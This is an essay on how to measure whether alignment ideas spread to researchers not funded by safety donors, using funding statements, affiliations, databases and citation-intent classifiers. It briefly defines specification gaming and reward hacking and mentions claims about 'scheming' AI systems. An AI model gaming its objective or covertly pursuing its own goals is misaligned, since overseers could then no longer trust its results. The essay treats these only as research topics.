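# Measuring the adoption of AI alignment ideas by researchers without safety funding

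## What counts as an alignment idea, an adopter and a funding tie

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. The modern field took shape mostly outside university departments. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a magazine article on the field's habits and finances, it grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. Until quite recently most academics wrote it off as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal. US federal agencies had little appetite for the work, so most of the organisations doing it turned to private donors who worry about the risks of advanced AI. These donors are safety philanthropy, for short. They paid for researchers, for training programmes and for some university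 groups. (Transformer's own main funder is the largest of them, Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses.)

Since then, both the number of alignment papers and the donors' funding have grown. This makes it unclear whether scientists with no stake in that funding find the ideas useful, or whether people work on them because they are paid to.

### Why use by outsiders serves as a test

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the field's customs, describes four ways ideas spread: online community-building (career advising and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Donors can pay for all four, so a count of papers, posts or workshop places partly measures how much donors spent.

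Safety donors have far less influence over a laboratory they do not fund. The laboratory has its own grants to report on and students to get through their degrees. If a student there builds a thesis chapter on an alignment idea, a likely reason is that the idea helped with something the laboratory already wanted to do. The choice is informative because it takes up the laboratory's time and computing.

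Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on interpretability themselves, drily described its attractions in 2024: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." More interpretability papers would not refute Hendrycks's explanation, because he would predict them, but steady use by researchers whom the grantmakers do not pay would count against it.

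The argument has a weak point, though, because other money may pay for the same use. A company that sells a chatbot has commercial reasons to care about how training on human feedback goes wrong, and it can fund a university group to study this. Governments now run alignment grant programmes too. So if a group without safety philanthropy takes up an idea, we can rule out that those donors paid for it, but several other explanations remain. One is student demand. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and a supervisor may follow the students without being much impressed by the ideas.

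The test is even less reliable when an idea fails it. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support" the cost of training frontier models, and Krueger described researchers who feel that their work matters less if they lack access to such models. An idea that can only be tried on a frontier model may spread slowly among universities because of cost and access alone.

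### What makes an idea an alignment idea

One could classify research by its aim. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms AI systems cause. They find this view simple and appealing, but in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

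An alignment idea is a concept, method or finding that researchers developed while trying to make AI systems pursue intended goals, whatever other people later do with it. The definition depends on the aim of the people who developed the idea, not the aim of those who use it. Otherwise, a group that studies a failure of chatbot training only because it wants a better chatbot would not count as doing safety research, although it is the kind of adopter we want to find. An idea's origins are not always clear-cut, but this definition at least avoids having to judge the adopter's motives.

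Three such ideas make good test cases.

Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a second model trained on human judgments to score the chatbot's outputs. *Reward-model overoptimization* happens when further training raises that score but lowers the quality it is meant to measure. Similarly, a student who drills on past exam papers learns the subject at first, but eventually their practice marks keep rising while their understanding declines.

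A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a large set, so that people can try to interpret them. Somebody who tastes a soup and names the five ingredients in it, out of the thousands a shop sells, is doing something similar. (The analogy flatters the method a little, since the features arrive without names and people have to work out what each one stands for.)

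*Specification gaming* is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended result. For example, if a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, some will hang up on difficult customers. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, the usual near-synonym is "reward hacking".

Each of these ideas poses a different problem for the test. Overoptimization directly affects products, so company money is the main rival explanation for its adoption. Sparse autoencoders belong to mechanistic interpretability, where Hendrycks suspects that grantmakers have had an influence. Specification gaming is hard to track by name, because a group may study exactly this behaviour without using the term, or use the term more loosely.

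### Four degrees of uptake

A citation takes only a sentence and usually doesn't commit its author to anything. It helps to separate what a group does with an idea into four degrees. The example sentences below are invented, and all concern overoptimization so that only the degree varies.

| Degree | What the group does | Invented sentence from a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Names the idea in passing | "Known difficulties of training on human feedback include cost, disagreement among raters and reward-model overoptimization." |
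| Use | Relies on the idea to do its own work | "Following earlier work on overoptimization, we stopped training when human ratings fell while the reward model's score still rose." |
| Extension | Adds to the idea or carries it to a new setting | "We find the same decline in models that write code, and it sets in earlier when fewer raters supply the judgments." |
| Challenge | Tests the idea and reports trouble with it | "We repeated the experiment with human raters in place of a model and could not reproduce the reported decline." |

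Only use, extension and challenge count as uptake. A rough check for borderline cases is to remove the sentence and see what else in the paper would have to change. Nothing would if the sentence only mentions the idea, but removing a use would leave some step of the method without a reason. A paper that does more than one of these things is best recorded under the most demanding.

A challenge to an idea counts as adoption, because a group that spends months trying to break a result has judged it worth that time. A field whose ideas circulate among friends badly needs such groups. Transformer quotes researchers who worry that claims about "scheming" AI systems (systems that covertly pursue goals of their own) come mostly from a small set of overlapping authors. Those authors can extend one another's work indefinitely without anyone outside checking it. Because challenges count, adoption doesn't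 imply endorsement. Ten challenges from unfunded groups would show that an idea had reached the wider field, and might also show that it was wrong.

Under this scheme, an adopter is a research group that takes up an idea it did not originate. The definition is harder to apply when researchers change jobs. A researcher who leaves a safety organisation for a university post and continues the same project does not count as a new adopter.

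### The donors, and the money that is not theirs

A funding tie is any support from safety philanthropy to a paper, its authors or their laboratory, whether money, a fellowship, computing time or a prize. Free software that anybody can download does not count, because otherwise nearly everyone would have a tie. Applying this definition requires a list of donors, of which four matter most.

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Coefficient Giving's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Much of this money never leads to machine learning papers. It includes $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, and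 $160 million to start Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Soon after the name change, Transformer reported a much lower figure of more than $205 million since January 2024 for groups "navigating transformative AI". The two totals presumably define the funding differently, so no single total is a reliable measure of the field's funding.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives an expected total of $34.92 million for the round, and SFF estimates $20 million to $40 million for 2026. Most recipients in 2025 were non-profits, but the list also includes $170,000 for a Responsible AI laboratory at Cornell, recommended by a panel concerned with fairness, and $101,000 for a language-processing group at the University of Toronto. A researcher's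 university affiliation or topic is therefore weak evidence of whether a funding tie exists.

The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, often to one person or a new project. It has made more than 820 since 2017, worth just under $35 million in all, or a little over $40,000 each on average, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. It is now closing, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with about $1 million. The outgoing managers explain in *Closing the LTFF* that up to three-quarters of the old fund's remaining balance will be distributed mainly through Lightcone Commons, a pooled grant round. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, both contributed to that pool. The same donors can therefore fund a researcher under several names, and a search of acknowledgments for one name will miss the others.

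The Future of Life Institute gave $26.7 million to charitable organisations in 2025, and a single donor supplied 99% of its revenue, according to its audited *Financial Statements*. The recipients highlighted in its *2025 Grants* work mostly on policy, media and advocacy. Its funding is tied to academic research more through awards to individuals. Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026* describes an institute award that supports a doctoral student for five years and covers tuition, fees, a stipend of up to $40,000 a year and $10,000 a year for research costs at universities in the US, UK or Canada. Other private donors, including Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic, also belong on a working list of funders.

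Money from company laboratories and government programmes does not count as a funding tie. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for alignment research out of business income and investors' money, and they have a direct interest in the results. Governments answer to taxpayers. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. However, Coefficient Giving has grown greatly since then.

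Public, corporate and philanthropic money can mix in a single grant programme. The Alignment Project, led by the British government's AI Security Institute, has made its first 60 awards and raised its total to £27 million. Its backers include two public bodies, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and UK Research and Innovation, as well as Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, a private foundation. CIFAR (2026) announced that four Canadian projects under the programme will each receive $165,000 for a year. These projects draw on game theory, statistics and physics, so their researchers look like the newcomers that a study of adoption is meant to find. But a coder has to decide whether their money is public, corporate or philanthropic. The same problem arose in 2023, when Open Philanthropy put $5 million into the US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme on safe learning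 systems. A researcher could win that grant, acknowledge only the National Science Foundation, and have an unmentioned tie to Open Philanthropy.

### Linked, other-funded and undeclared papers

With the donor list in hand, each paper that takes up an idea goes into one of three classes. (How one finds the ties in practice, from acknowledgments and affiliations, is a subject of its own.)

A *linked* paper is one on which somebody has detected a tie to a safety organisation or funder. The classification is only as reliable as the list of organisations and funders it uses, and these lists vary. The largest count so far, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers about 2,300 safety papers from the three main machine learning conferences and finds a verified connection for about 600. But its list includes company laboratories and research institutes as well as donors. Google DeepMind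 appears on 107 papers and OpenAI on 74, while 120 credit Open Philanthropy. A linked paper in that count may therefore have received no philanthropic money.

An *other-funded* paper declares its funding, none of which comes from safety philanthropy. A typical example would be a paper that names a national research council as its only funder.

An *undeclared* paper has no funding statement. Its authors may have had no outside money, or only a university salary, or a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute that they forgot to mention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a study of funding acknowledgments at top AI conferences, warns that disclosures are "sometimes omitted or forgotten", so counts based on them are probably too low.

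The 1,700 or so papers without a detected link are a mixture of other-funded papers, undeclared papers and papers whose ties the search missed, so they cannot all be counted as independent. An independent group and a grantee who neglected to declare a grant could both publish a paper that names no funder, so a missing declaration does not distinguish them. Only other-funded papers provide positive evidence of independence from safety philanthropy, because their authors declared their funding and named other sources.

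A funding statement that names no safety funder still doesn't prove that a paper has no tie to one, because the statement usually covers one paper, while a tie can run through an author or the whole laboratory. Suppose a paper's funding statement lists only a national research council, but its second author holds one of the five-year fellowships described above. The paper looks other-funded from the statement alone, but becomes linked once somebody checks the second author.

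Company funding needs its own category within the other-funded class. It falls in that class because a company is not a philanthropic donor. But a group with a grant from an AI developer is independent only of safety philanthropy, not of the alignment field, because the big developers run alignment teams and promote those teams' ideas. In the acknowledgments study, the share of papers at top AI conferences with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, and Big Tech-funded papers were more cited and more insular than others. Pooling company-funded papers with papers from publicly funded groups could make an idea look more widely adopted than it is.

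The safest practice is to flag every paper with company support, including those that also thank a public agency, and to report uptake with and without the flagged papers. If removing them eliminates almost all of an idea's uptake among groups with other funding, that uptake probably came from industry.

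## Funding statements and affiliations as evidence of ties

To sort papers into linked, other-funded and undeclared ones, a coder starts with the funding statement, usually a few sentences in the acknowledgments, and the affiliations listed under the title. Anyone can read these, and a computer can process thousands of them. But both leave things out, and most of the omissions make a grantee look like an outsider.

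### From an acknowledgment to a code

The most useful model is *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025), which counts the papers at ten top AI conferences that companies helped fund. Its final set of 49,811 papers comes from Scopus, a commercial publication database that takes funder names from acknowledgments.

The team first collected funder names. Organisations such as OpenAI often publish outside the conferences, so the team also took names from papers up to two citation steps away. This gave 78,333 names, not yet grouped by organisation, so "Microsoft", "Microsoft Azure" and "Microsoft Research" count as three.

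Next, one person went through the 4,206 names that occurred at least ten times and marked a funder as corporate if it was neither public nor non-profit. This gave 382 corporate names, which the team reduced to 216 by merging variants of the same company's name. Software then compared the remaining 74,000 or so names with those 216 and marked a name as corporate if it contained a match at least 90% similar. This added 2,754 names, for a total of 3,136 corporate names.

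The division of labour between the coder and the automatic step is sensible, because the names the coder read are only 5% of the list but account for 74% of all funder appearances. However, the automatic step can only find more variants of companies already on the list. This hardly matters for Google, but it would matter for safety donors, because small grants like the Long-Term Future Fund's each produce few papers.

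Loose matching also produces false positives. For example, "Intel" matches the start of "Intelligence", a word in the names of many funders in this field.

How far can software get with rare names? Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026), in *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, tried it on 7.4 million distinct funder names from Web of Science, another commercial database. Their program put the names in lower case, picked out abbreviations and grouped near-identical spellings. It then compared each group with a reference list of organisations, trying exact names before partial ones and abbreviations last. People checked the commonest leftovers by hand. (The team also tried large language models as judges of the matches, but the models tended to merge different organisations or to be confidently wrong.)

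The program matched 1.9 million funder names, which account for 72% of all funder mentions. It was much more likely to match common names. It matched all but three of the 2,901 names that occurred at least a thousand times, but failed to match about 74% of those that occurred ten times or fewer.

When a name fits several organisations, Dalsgaard and colleagues choose one from the same country as an author, and if that doesn't settle it, the one most common in the reference data. Suppose a doctoral student in Germany thanks "the FLI" for a fellowship. This could mean the Future of Life Institute, which is American, or the Friedrich-Loeffler-Institut, Germany's federal institute for animal health. If both were candidates, the rule would select the German institute.

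A study of only a dozen donors can avoid most of this by listing every name each donor has used and searching the full text of the acknowledgments for them. For Coefficient Giving, the list includes "Open Philanthropy", "Open Phil" and probably "Good Ventures", Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. A 2023 call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, lists the donor as "Open Philanthropy Project LLC", and a coder who relied on the "LLC" would classify it as a company.

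Gnewuch and colleagues only had to separate companies from everyone else, so their rule puts a non-profit safety donor in the same class as the European Union's research programme. Measuring uptake by outsiders requires separate classes for safety donors, companies, public bodies and other charities, plus one for names that nobody can identify.

It is also better to record every funder of a paper and classify the paper afterwards. If the authors thank both a research council and the Long-Term Future Fund, the paper is linked, even if the council paid for nearly all of it. If a coder records only the main funder, the data won't show that link.

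### Why a missing statement is weak evidence

According to Gnewuch and colleagues, 61% of the papers at the ten conferences between 2018 and 2022 had recorded funding. Industry funded 10% of all papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. At ICML and ICLR, the two machine learning conferences in the study, public or non-profit bodies funded only 36% of papers, and 53% had no recorded funding. At AAAI and IJCAI, the two general AI conferences, 27% had no recorded funding.

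It would be odd if ICML authors were really so much poorer than AAAI authors. Some of the 53% surely had no outside money, but there are several other ways for a paper to end up in that group:

- The authors work for a company. A team that writes a paper on salary has no grant to acknowledge, so a study of acknowledgments will record no funding, even if the employer is one of the richest companies in the world.
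- The authors had a grant and left it out.
- The authors named a funder and the database failed to record it. Gnewuch and colleagues cite two studies that found errors in Scopus's funding fields.
- The coder couldn't identify the funder. Where online information was too thin to confirm that a funder was a company, the Göttingen team marked it as "non-funded". Taken literally, this puts a paper whose only funder was obscure among the papers with no funding, and a small donor to individual researchers is easily obscure.

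The 36% is no safer as a measure of independence, since it can include papers that safety philanthropy paid for.

A missing funding statement is evidence against a tie only to the extent that papers with ties are less likely than others to lack one. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 papers have a tie to safety philanthropy and that 530 of the 1,000 have no recorded funding, to match the 53%. (The other numbers here are invented.) If grantees and everyone else omit their funders equally often, about 133 of the 530 have a tie. That is 25%, the same as in the whole set, so the missing record is not evidence either way. If grantees report their funders more often, and only 40% of their papers lack a record, then 100 of the 530 have a tie, or 19%. The drop from 25% to 19% is some evidence against a tie, but not enough to call the papers without recorded funding independent.

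A coder therefore needs the omission rate among grantees, and can estimate it by finding the papers that came out of a donor's published list of grants and counting how many don't name the donor. Searching acknowledgments for the donor's name is also useful, because donors' lists have gaps. *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas, 2016) mentions an earlier study of the Austrian Science Fund in which more than half of the publications it had funded were found only through acknowledgments.

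Paul-Hus and colleagues cite work by Rigby on researchers who overstate their funding, either by acknowledging support they didn't receive or by attaching a grant to papers it barely supported so that the grant looks productive. An acknowledgment of a safety donor is therefore good evidence of a tie, but weaker evidence that the donor paid for that paper.

Conference disclosure rules partly explain why some papers don't mention their authors' ties. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched the text of 10,772 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR between 2015 and 2019. Roughly 15% to 20% of the papers with purely academic affiliations mentioned a company in their acknowledgments, but only three of all the papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Medical journals require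 authors to name their funding sources, and Hagendorff and Meding wanted machine learning conferences to ask for transparency statements too.

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to declare the funding behind their work and, separately, any competing interests outside it. The 53% figure comes from ICML and ICLR, which left disclosure largely to custom in those years. If a paper mentions no funding, that is therefore somewhat better evidence of no funding in a NeurIPS paper from after the change than in an ICML paper from the same year, though it still depends on authors following the rule. Because disclosure rules vary by conference and year, a careful coder records the rule in force for each paper.

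### What the databases hold

Web of Science has indexed funding acknowledgments since August 2008. It stores the full text of each acknowledgment, along with the funder names and grant numbers extracted from it. Paul-Hus and colleagues found that the share of publications with such text rose from 33% in 2009 to 55% in 2015. A series that starts in 2005 will show a large increase in funded research, but most of that increase comes from the start of indexing.

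For machine learning, the gaps in Web of Science are the bigger difficulty. Articles and reviews made up 73% of the publications that Paul-Hus and colleagues examined, but over 99% of those with funding text. Their analysis covers journal indexes, while machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Funding text accompanied 44% of publications in English but no more than 0.1% of those in Spanish, German or French.

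Scopus covers conferences, and it added funding fields in July 2013. Paul-Hus and colleagues noted that these fields gave the funders' names and grant numbers but not the full acknowledgment, so a researcher who doubted an entry had to check the paper. The version available to the Göttingen team also had no NeurIPS papers, so they used ICML instead. Their figures for machine learning therefore omit the field's largest conference, which is also the one with a disclosure rule.

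OpenAlex is free, so it is the natural choice for a small project, but it is changing quickly. Rogue Scholar's *Open funding metadata* explains that until recently OpenAlex took funding information only from Crossref, a registry that depends on what publishers supply. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck, 2024) compared publications from African journals using data from late 2023, and found OpenAlex's funder information less complete than its author and publication information.

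OpenAlex expanded its funding data at the turn of 2026, reporting that it had extracted 27 million funder links from the full text of papers and had begun to take data directly from 15 funders (OpenAlex 2026). An outside check in March, *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, traced some of the new information to landing pages, full text in formats other than PDF, and n-grams (short runs of words). The data were still changing, and Rogue Scholar warns that the figures in its own comparison may have changed since. Two searches of OpenAlex a few months apart could therefore give different funders for the same paper. A count that rises between 2025 and 2026 may reflect only better extraction, so any study that uses OpenAlex has to state the date of its copy.

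Dalsgaard and colleagues compared OpenAlex as it stood in September 2025, before most of this, with Web of Science and with Dimensions, a commercial database that also collects grant records. They read the funding sections of sampled papers and checked which funders each database had identified. In the table, recall is the share of a paper's real funders that the database found, and precision is the share of the funders the database listed that were correct.

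| Database | Average recall | Average precision | Papers with every funder found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 78% | 96% | 54% |
| OpenAlex | 68% | 94% | 42% |
| Dimensions | 68% | 88% | 48% |

The Web of Science figures are based on 250 papers and the others on samples of 100. All the papers came from Web of Science, which probably gives it some advantage.

High precision means that a funder in the record is nearly always real. The last column is more worrying for a study of uptake. Suppose a paper lists funding from a national research council and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the database records only the council. The paper then looks other-funded when it is linked. Software also fails most often to match rare funder names, so the small safety donors are likely to be missing more often than the councils.

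These figures are also of little help in interpreting the 53%. The samples for OpenAlex and Dimensions included only papers with at least one recorded funder, so the test could not show how often a database records no funder when the paper names one.

For a study of a few hundred or a few thousand machine learning papers, the better course is to skip the databases. The main conferences put their papers online, and Hagendorff and Meding managed to extract searchable text from 99.7% of those they downloaded. A script has to look beyond the heading "Acknowledgments", though. Gnewuch and colleagues thank their own two funders, a German state ministry and the VW Foundation, in a note on the first page. (The foundation is a charity and independent of the car maker, so their own paper would be a small test for their matching software.)

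### Ties that a statement can miss

Even a complete and accurate set of funding statements would miss some ties, because authors tend to list the grants that paid for the paper. Evidence of other support often appears elsewhere.

A grant to a whole centre can create a tie that a paper's funding statement doesn't show. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), a study of technology companies' money in universities, describes the Vector Institute in Toronto, which gets most of its funding from governments and about a third from industry. A member who writes a paper on a government grant may thank only the government, although companies help fund the institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to a Cornell laboratory also supports the whole laboratory, so the coder has to look up a laboratory's funders as well as the paper's.

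Fellowships, such as the Future of Life Institute's, support a person across projects, including those officially funded by a supervisor's research council grant. A student may thank the institute in a thesis but forget to do so in a paper with six authors. Prizes are even less likely to be acknowledged in later papers because they reward work already done. Abdalla and Abdalla had to consult professors' websites and published CVs to find company awards, and these are the obvious places to look for safety prizes too.

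Mentoring is the hardest tie to detect from a paper. A programme may pair a student with an experienced alignment researcher for an hour a week and perhaps pay a small stipend. The paper may list the mentor as a co-author or thank them for comments without mentioning the programme. Even when little money is involved, the tie matters because the mentor may have supplied the idea, in which case the student's group did not adopt it independently.

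Computing time is often paid for through a long chain of funders. Dalsgaard and colleagues declare theirs with unusual care. They used a cluster at Indiana University through an allocation from ACCESS, a national programme, and they list the five NSF grants that support the programme. That money was public, and readers can trace it. If a company or donor gives computing credits instead, researchers may mention them only in a line of thanks, or not think of them as funding. Gnewuch and colleagues make the same point about industry support, which includes access to models, data and expertise, none of which has to appear in a funder field.

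Donors also give money to other organisations to distribute. The clearest case is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Open Philanthropy writes in its description of its grant to the programme that NSF "will regrant the funds" to research projects.

Someone who reads only a grant winner's paper may miss the tie to Open Philanthropy, but that tie was public. The call for proposals carried the logos of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures on its cover, and NSF described the programme as a partnership with both when it announced $10.9 million in awards. Award records can also show the tie. For example, the grants website GrantEngine reproduces the record for a project that tests its methods on small autonomous vehicles, which includes a statement that a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy supports the research.

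A coder can find this tie by looking up the grant number given in the funding statement. This is a good reason to record grant numbers as well as funder names. NSF funds a lot of work with no connection to safety philanthropy, so its name alone is not evidence of a tie.

How to classify a paper from a co-funded programme is a matter of judgment. It is linked under the definition used here, because some of the money came from a safety donor. But public reviewers chose the project, and if the donor's $5 million was part of the programme's $20 million, most of the money was public too. Flagging co-funded programmes separately lets the reader see whether the result depends on them.

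Companies have also co-sponsored government research programmes, so checking grant numbers helps flag company ties too. Abdalla and Abdalla report, for example, that Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million NSF programme on fairness in AI.

### What affiliations add, and where they mislead

Affiliations can show ties that acknowledgments omit. When researchers work at a safety organisation or a company laboratory, their employer pays for the research, so they have no outside funder to acknowledge, but the employer's name is usually at the top of the first page. A coder who uses both sources can move many of these papers out of the undeclared class.

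Hagendorff and Meding classified papers on a large scale by searching their affiliation sections for words from two lists, one for universities (such as "University", "EPFL" and "Planck") and one for companies. They counted a paper with words from both lists as mixed. At least one of the words appeared in 90.2% of the papers, and the rest were left unclassified. Between 2015 and 2019, the share of mixed papers rose by 3.6 percentage points a year, the share of purely academic papers fell by 2.9, and the share from industry alone hardly changed.

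The company list includes the Vector Institute, although governments supply most of its money. It omits OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, so a joint paper by OpenAI and Berkeley would count as purely academic. This would make little difference to most questions about industry, but it could matter for alignment because OpenAI researchers wrote some of the field's best-known early papers. Anyone compiling a list for safety research has to decide explicitly how to classify each laboratory that sits between company, charity and university, and publish those decisions.

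Hagendorff and Meding also point out that their method cannot detect when an author with posts at both a university and a company lists only one. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the Vector Institute's faculty has included a vice-president of Google and the heads of AI at other companies. If one of them listed only a university address on a paper, the paper would look academic. A professor's tie to an alignment non-profit where they work one day a week could go unnoticed in the same way.

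An affiliation also describes an author's position at only one moment. Interns often list the company on a paper and then return to their universities. Their next paper on the same subject may list only the university, which makes an idea they brought back from the company look like independent uptake. Former employers therefore matter even when they no longer pay the author, and a coder can only notice such a move by comparing the author's present affiliation with earlier ones.

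The opposite mistake is to treat any past job as a permanent tie. A summer spent at Google as a student twelve years ago doesn't mean that a professor's laboratory is funded by Google. Whether a past connection still counts depends on when it ended and what the person was working on, neither of which appears in the affiliation line.

### Looking up the authors instead of the paper

Most of these gaps come from treating the paper as the unit of analysis. Abdalla and Abdalla instead studied individual professors, searching the websites and CVs of the 267 tenure-track research faculty in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 large technology companies. They checked whether each professor had won a grant or award from one of the companies, whether a company had paid for any of the professor's doctoral or postdoctoral training, and whether the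 professor had ever worked for one, including as an intern or consultant.

When only grants and awards counted as ties, 77 professors had a tie, 72 had none, and there was too little published information to tell for the other 118. The 77 were 52% of the professors with known funding. When training and employment also counted, the number with a tie rose to 125 and the number with none fell to 23, which raised the share to 84%. Asking about people's careers uncovered many more ties than asking about their grants, and a funding statement would seldom have disclosed those career ties.

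These percentages are less certain than they look because 118 professors could not be classified. If none of the 118 had a grant or award from the companies, the true share would be 29%, and if all of them did, it would be 73%. On the wider criterion, the range is 47% to 91%. The headline figures leave these professors out, which assumes that professors who publish little about their funding resemble those who publish a lot. Perhaps they do, but professors with company grants might have reasons to be more or less open about them. A study of safety philanthropy should report the range.

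Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at professors who had published on AI ethics. Of the 33 with known funding, 19 had received a grant or award from the companies, and 32 had some financial tie. The second figure is striking, but the group is small and the criterion is broad, since a single internship counts as a tie. They then applied the method to 17 position papers on the ethics or social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that 10 had at least one author with a past or present financial tie.

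The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco-industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists, and the comparison is meant to provoke. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that it is polarising and imperfect, and they don't claim that the companies set out to distort research. The counts don't depend on the comparison. The choice of universities is a more serious limitation, because money concentrates at elite institutions and the share of professors with ties may be much lower elsewhere.

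To apply the method to safety philanthropy, coders would need to date each tie. Abdalla and Abdalla counted support from any point in a career, which suits their concern with lasting influence. But to judge whether a donor's money led a group to take up an idea, one needs to know whether the money came before the paper, and by how long. A fellowship that began the year after the paper appeared cannot have funded the work, though it may have been a reward for it.

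The other change is to check fewer people, concentrating on papers that already appear to have non-safety funding. The papers in Hagendorff and Meding's collection had about four authors each, so a sample of 200 papers would mean looking up roughly 800 careers, three times as many as in the Grey Hoodie study. Mistakes about papers with undeclared funding matter less, because nobody should be relying on those papers as evidence, whereas a hidden fellowship can cause a paper to be wrongly counted as independent. A coder who checks even 50 apparently independent papers author by author can estimate roughly how often this happens.

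## Citations and co-authorship between funded and unfunded groups

A coder can use funding statements and affiliations to sort papers into linked, other-funded and undeclared ones. Citations between papers and co-authorship between researchers can help show whether ideas pass from one class to another, which the sorting alone doesn't show.

### Why a raw count is a weak measure

Suppose an alignment paper has 500 citations. If grantees of the same donors wrote 400 of the citing papers, the total mostly measures the size of that group. Even if outsiders wrote most of them, many may mention the paper without using its ideas.

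*How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023) follows nearly 60,000 new ideas through 38 million publications and gives several reasons for not relying on citations. Authors cite for many purposes besides acknowledging a debt. They also treat some papers as interchangeable, so a group may take an idea from one paper and cite another ("citation substitution"). Prominent papers and people attract citations beyond their relevance (the "Matthew effect"). Once an idea is widely known, authors stop citing its source ("obliteration by incorporation"). For example, few people who run a t-test cite the statistician who invented it.

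These distortions don't cancel out predictably. The Matthew effect makes an idea from a famous laboratory look more useful than it is, while obliteration makes a very successful idea look as if it is fading. Citation totals also depend on an idea's age. In the Göttingen data on AI conferences, papers most often cited work from two years earlier, so ideas from 2022 and 2025 are at different points on the citation curve and their totals are not comparable.

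### Sorting citations by function

A better method is to ask what each citation is for. Scholars have listed reasons for citing since the 1960s, and programs now try to assign the reason automatically from the sentence around the citation. Two collections of hand-labelled citations serve as the usual tests. SciCite has about 11,000 from many sciences and uses three labels. ACL-ARC has about 2,000 from research on language processing and uses six. Their labels correspond roughly to the four degrees of uptake defined earlier:

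| Degree | SciCite label | ACL-ARC label |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Background | Background, motivation, future |
| Use | Method | Uses |
| Extension | No label | Extends |
| Challenge | Part of "results comparison" | Part of "compares or contrasts" |

Neither collection has a separate label for disagreement. A paper that confirms an earlier result and a paper that fails to reproduce it can both be labelled "comparison", so a program trained on these labels cannot pick out challenges. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that David Pride and Petr Knoth later divided the comparison class into similarities, differences and disagreement. It also suggests that citations which criticise a paper should generally not count towards its impact. Excluding them may suit someone ranking papers, but a study of uptake has to keep them, because a challenge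 counts as uptake.

Koloveas and colleagues tested the accuracy of twelve open language models on both collections, first giving them instructions and a few examples. They then trained the best model further on the labelled citations. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100.

| Classifier | SciCite (three labels) | ACL-ARC (six labels) |
|---|---|---|
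| Best model, instructions and examples only | 80 | 62 |
| Same model after further training | 87 | 68 |
| Best earlier result they list | 89 | 77 |

The twelve models are old and small enough to run on a desktop computer, so larger models may well do better. *CiteFusion* (2024), which combines several classifiers, reports a score nearly 8% above the previous best on the six-label set, with gains on the rare "extends" label.

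It is hard to know how much to trust any score for "extends". According to *Leveraging GANs for citation intent classification* (2025), ACL-ARC contains only 72 such citations, about 4% of the total, and the standard test portion has 139 citations of all kinds. At that rate the test portion would include five or six extensions, so one more correct answer would raise the share found by nearly 20 percentage points.

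The rarity of extensions also causes problems when a classifier is used. If a classifier reads 1,000 citations of an alignment paper, 40 of which are extensions, it might find 30 of the 40 and mislabel only 3% of the other 960, or about 29, as extensions. About half of the 59 citations it labels as extensions would then be mistakes.

People don't agree on these labels either, which limits how good a program can be. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had three people label the same citation sentences as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it, or neither. One of them judged 23% of the sentences to be supporting, another 39% and the third 42%. A language model's labels matched the majority view with a kappa of 0.60. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

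In the same study, GPT-5.1 wrote a replacement for each citation sentence, and the three people labelled the replacements too. By majority vote, the share of contrasting citations fell from 26% to 18% and the share of supporting ones rose from 37% to 55%. If researchers increasingly let language models draft their discussions of earlier work, disagreement with alignment ideas will seem to decline over time even if nobody has changed their mind. And if funded and unfunded groups use such tools at different rates, a comparison between them could reflect a difference in writing habits.

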